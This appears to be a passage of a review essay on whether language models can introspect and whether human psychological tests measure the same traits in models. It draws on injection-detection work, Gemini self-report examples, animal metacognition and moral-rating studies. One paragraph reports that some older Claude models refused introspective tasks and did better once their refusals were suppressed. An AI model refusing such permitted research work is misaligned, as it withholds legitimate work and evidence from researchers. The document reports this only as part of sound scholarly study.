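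Accurate reports are not enough to justify attributing these states to a model. The threshold rule that prints "my activations were altered" produces reports that depend on an internal state and could not come from the prompt alone, but a simple trigger fully explains them. Singh and colleagues compare this to a bimetallic strip, which bends as it warms. Saying that the strip represents temperature adds no explanation unless some larger system uses the strip to stand for temperature.

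They suggest three kinds of evidence that would make a second-order explanation more plausible. A state that represents "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality. Other processes in the model should use it, for example to hedge an answer. Researchers should also be able to separate the state from whatever usually triggers it. If a detector responds to large activations, researchers could test it on large activations that haven't been altered and on alterations that don't change the size.

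The main weakness of the second-order condition is that nobody knows how to test it directly. Singh and colleagues concede this, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another. A critic could fairly object that they require evidence no experiment can provide.

Research on people suggests that progress on this problem is possible. Psychologists compare two accounts of confidence by working out what each predicts. On a first-order account, the evidence that decides an answer also sets the confidence in it. On a second-order account, a partly separate process evaluates the decision, which makes it easier to explain how people sometimes realise at once that they have pressed the wrong key. Researchers can make similar comparisons for models, and can also examine their internal computations.

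The condition also matters less for some purposes. A crude trigger that reliably detected tampering would still be useful to a developer. Singh and colleagues object mainly to describing such an ability in words that suggest the model inspects its own states. They do not accuse the researchers they criticise of claiming that it does.

### Accounts that make self-knowledge easier

The second-order condition fits theories on which people monitor their own minds, either through a kind of inner sense or by forming thoughts about their thoughts. Other philosophers think self-knowledge usually works differently. Peter Carruthers argues that people interpret themselves with the same abilities they use to interpret others. Alex Byrne defends a "transparency" account, on which a person who wonders "Do I believe it will rain?" answers by considering whether it will rain.

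Models could meet both standards more easily. On Carruthers's account, GPT-4o would be doing something humanlike if it inferred an attitude to Putin from an essay it had just written. On Byrne's, a model could find out whether it believes that Paris is the capital of France by considering whether Paris is the capital. Neither account does much to explain how a model detects an injected concept before it has written anything to interpret, when no fact about the outside world would reveal the injection. Singh and colleagues accept that the inferential standard is easier to meet, but say that meeting it is not what makes claims of introspective awareness interesting.

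Comșa and Shanahan propose that a model's self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process connects that state or mechanism to the report. They deliberately do not require privileged access. They gave Google's Gemini models two tasks in late 2024 to show how the definition works.

In the first example, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a short poem about elephants and described its creative process. The description included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model could not do. Comșa and Shanahan attribute the description to imitation of human writers and do not count it as introspection.

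In the second example, Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote a sentence about elephants and judged whether its temperature setting was high or low. At a low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered "low". At a high setting, it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "high". The setting influenced the judgment through the sentence, so these reports meet the definition. Comșa and Shanahan chose the examples to explain a concept, not to measure accuracy, and note that the model was sometimes wrong.

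Song and colleagues object that anyone who read the sentence could have made the same guess. Self-reports would be valuable if they provided information that an outside evaluator could not, but these do not. Comșa and Shanahan suggest that a model could do the same reasoning in a hidden monologue. This does not answer the objection, because an outsider could still ask the model for a sentence and judge it. Song and colleagues proposed their equal-compute standard for this reason.

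Even if Carruthers is right that people infer their self-knowledge, it can still pass this test, because they often infer it from feelings and silent speech that nobody else observes. In the temperature example, all the evidence is in the text. Privileged access is therefore a reasonable minimum requirement on most accounts of introspection, while the case for requiring second-order computation depends much more on which theory of human self-knowledge is correct.

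It can also be unclear whose state a model is reporting. If a developer gives a model the record of another model's conversation, it will continue as if it had written the earlier replies itself. Comșa and Shanahan therefore asked for the sentence and the judgment in a single response. They regard each response as the work of one entity, although the model still produces it word by word.

### Lessons from people and animals

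People's explanations of their own behaviour are often wrong. In a 1977 review, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared several identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right, but none gave its position as a reason. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their actions with plausible theories about why anyone would act that way, which is why outside observers tend to give the same explanations.

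Judgments of one's own memory can mislead in a similar way. Singh and colleagues cite work by Asher Koriat showing that people may use cues such as familiarity, rather than the memory itself, to judge how well they will remember something. An accurate judgment can therefore come from a shortcut, just as a model can use how hard a question looks to predict whether it will answer correctly.

These findings give reason to distrust a model's fluent explanation of itself, especially since its training text contains many human explanations, including invented ones. But an invented explanation does not prove that a model has no introspection. The shoppers who were wrong about why they chose the stockings could still have reported a toothache correctly.

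Research on animals shows how a similar dispute can make progress. In a 2001 experiment, Robert Hampton let rhesus monkeys decline some memory tests. The monkeys did better on tests they chose to take than on those they had to take, which suggested that they knew when they remembered. Carruthers replied in 2008 that simpler states could explain such behaviour. An animal with only a weak tendency towards each answer may take the safe option of declining without representing its own uncertainty.

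More behavioural experiments could not easily settle this, because both explanations predicted that animals would avoid difficult trials. Neuroscientists then looked for confidence signals in the brain. Adam Kepecs and colleagues (2008) found neurons in rats whose activity reflected the animal's confidence in a decision it had just made, and related this confidence to what it did next. Singh and colleagues conclude that progress required combining behavioural and neural evidence.

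Researchers can record and change every activation in a language model whose weights are public. For this reason, Singh and colleagues call combined evidence "a realistic standard", and they describe Macar and colleagues' work on how Gemma detects injections as a first step towards it.

Attributing these states to models is harder to justify than attributing them to monkeys for two other reasons. Unlike a monkey, a model has been trained on descriptions of uncertainty that it could imitate. Monkeys' brains also resemble ours through common descent, so similar behaviour is more likely to have a similar cause. A model's humanlike answer therefore needs more evidence from inside the model to justify the same conclusion.

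### Whether a human test measures the same thing in a model

A score on a psychological test should change when the meaning of a question changes and stay about the same when only the formatting changes, but models can fail to meet either requirement.

Lin describes research in which GPT models seemed to have humanlike preferences in moral dilemmas, such as saving more lives. Oh and Demberg found that many of these preferences reversed when they changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". Rephrasing the instruction to answer in one word as a polite question also changed the judgments.

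Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, found the opposite failure. They took 30 descriptions of moral or immoral acts and changed a few words, sometimes a single letter, so that the meaning changed greatly. They had 374 Americans rate either the original or the reworded acts from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), and had four models rate both. The table shows some average ratings.

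| Act | People | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | −2.94 | −3.90 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shave him | 0.48 | −3.82 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 | 3.86 |
| Campaigning to release rightfully convicted prisoners | −1.35 | 3.81 |
| Taking a shortcut in a marathon in order to win | −2.51 | −3.80 |
| Running on the course in a marathon in order to win | 1.22 | −3.90 |

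The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher on the original acts, but at only 0.46 to 0.64 on the reworded ones. Rewording moved people's average ratings by 2.20 points, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1.18 for Llama 3.1 70B. The fourth model, Centaur, is a version of Llama trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments, and its ratings moved by only 1.25 points.

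Schröder and colleagues conclude that models respond to similar wording more than to similar meaning. The evidence is strongest for the two GPT models. Ratings of the original and reworded acts correlated at 0.80 for Llama and 0.83 for Centaur, but these correlations were not significantly higher than the 0.54 for people after correction for multiple comparisons. In a further test, however, rewording affected Llama's and Centaur's ratings differently from people's. The models may also have treated some odd phrases as misprints, despite an instruction that strange wording was not an error. No group appears to have repeated the test on current models.

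On its own, the near-perfect match on the original acts would have looked like excellent evidence of humanlike moral judgment. Any experiment that finds a humanlike effect with familiar material is open to the same doubt until someone changes the material's meaning and checks that the effect changes too.

Even a reliable test may measure different things in people and models. A test has measurement invariance when it measures the same thing in each group, which *Position* (2025) treats as necessary for comparing people's scores with models'. Personality questionnaires contain statements with opposite meanings, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". People who agree with one tend to disagree with the other, so a simple check is whether models do too.

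Models often agree both with statements that describe a trait and with statements that describe its opposite. *GYROval* (2026) describes a study in which scores from the two kinds of statement had correlations between −0.69 and −0.82 in people, but between 0.61 and 0.81 in language models. Response bias, such as a habit of agreeing, accounted for 9% to 16% of the variation in people's answers and 81% to 90% in models'. A model with a high score for extraversion may therefore just be agreeing with most statements.

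A model's answers can pass common statistical checks without measuring the intended traits. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a study of three models whose answers looked consistent on a standard measure but did not group into the five personality traits that the questionnaire is supposed to measure. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) states that models' answers group by the direction in which statements are scored, whatever trait the statements concern.

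Confidence ratings can have the same problem. *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements* found that people's confidence fell as tasks became harder, while GPT-4's stayed high and hardly varied. The same rating therefore meant different things for people and for GPT-4.

Strict measurement invariance is a disputed standard. *GYROval* points out that a widely used survey measure of human values fails it across countries, and that the political scientist who created the measure rejects it. So a failure of invariance does not by itself show that a model lacks the trait. But agreeing with opposite statements is a more basic problem than two countries interpreting a question differently.

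Researchers can test whether a model's score predicts its behaviour in other tasks. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) compares tests of sexism, racism and morality with models' behaviour in realistic tasks, and checks whether related tests agree. Scores on the word association test did not reliably predict which stereotypes would lead to biased decisions.

### Dismissing a capacity because it works differently

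Researchers can be too reluctant to credit a model with a capacity. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) describe two forms of this mistake in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*. One is to assume that a model that fails a test must lack the ability being tested. The other is to dismiss a model's success because the model solves the problem differently from people.

A model can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, just as a student who knows the material can fail an exam because of nerves. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experiment in which people seemed better than models at understanding deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions and practice. When another researcher gave models a few examples, the models did as well as people or better.

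A model may also need more computation to solve a problem. One experimental model had to fill the blank in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". It favoured "jars" after a few internal processing steps and "glow sticks" after more. A researcher who had tested it with only a few steps would have concluded that it could not solve the problem.

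Some failures of introspection may result from a tendency to refuse. Lindsey found that some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in introspective tasks, and that versions trained to avoid refusals did better. Gemma also did better when Macar and colleagues suppressed its refusals. A chatbot's denial that it notices anything is therefore weak evidence that it has nothing to report.

It is not always clear which task demands are irrelevant to the ability being tested. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers should test grammar by comparing the probabilities a model gives to two sentences, because asking it which sentence is better adds a separate task. But Song, Mahowald and Hu had to ask such questions when they tested introspection, because they were checking whether models' answers matched their probabilities.

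Millière and Rathkopf illustrate the other mistake with an imagined model that computes sums by a method no person uses. Whether the model can add depends on how generally the method works, not on how closely it resembles ours. The model can add if the method works for any numbers, whereas a model that had only memorised a table of sums could not, because it would fail on any sum missing from the table.

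One objection is that human thought is the only sensible standard, since people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and models learn from human text. A reply is that human abilities are a good place to start looking but should not be built into the definitions of these states. If remembering had to involve neurons, no computer could remember anything, and no experiment would be relevant to whether one could.

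Researchers can also set the human standard too high. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses a bias that the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation", judging other systems against an exaggerated picture of human ability. Few would conclude that the overconfident learners described by Nelson and Narens had no metacognition, but the same overconfidence in a model might well be taken as evidence against metacognition.

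These arguments weaken the case for requiring a model to use a human mechanism before researchers attribute a similar function to one of its states. They do not reduce the evidence needed to show that the state has that function. The second-order condition can be strict without making the mistake of requiring a human mechanism, because it concerns what a state represents and could apply to a brain or a computer. It would make that mistake if it required a separate monitoring system, but Singh and colleagues note that some second-order theories of introspection do not require one.

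Both sides can therefore agree to test for generality. A detector that worked only for injected concepts would be closer to the memorised table of sums.
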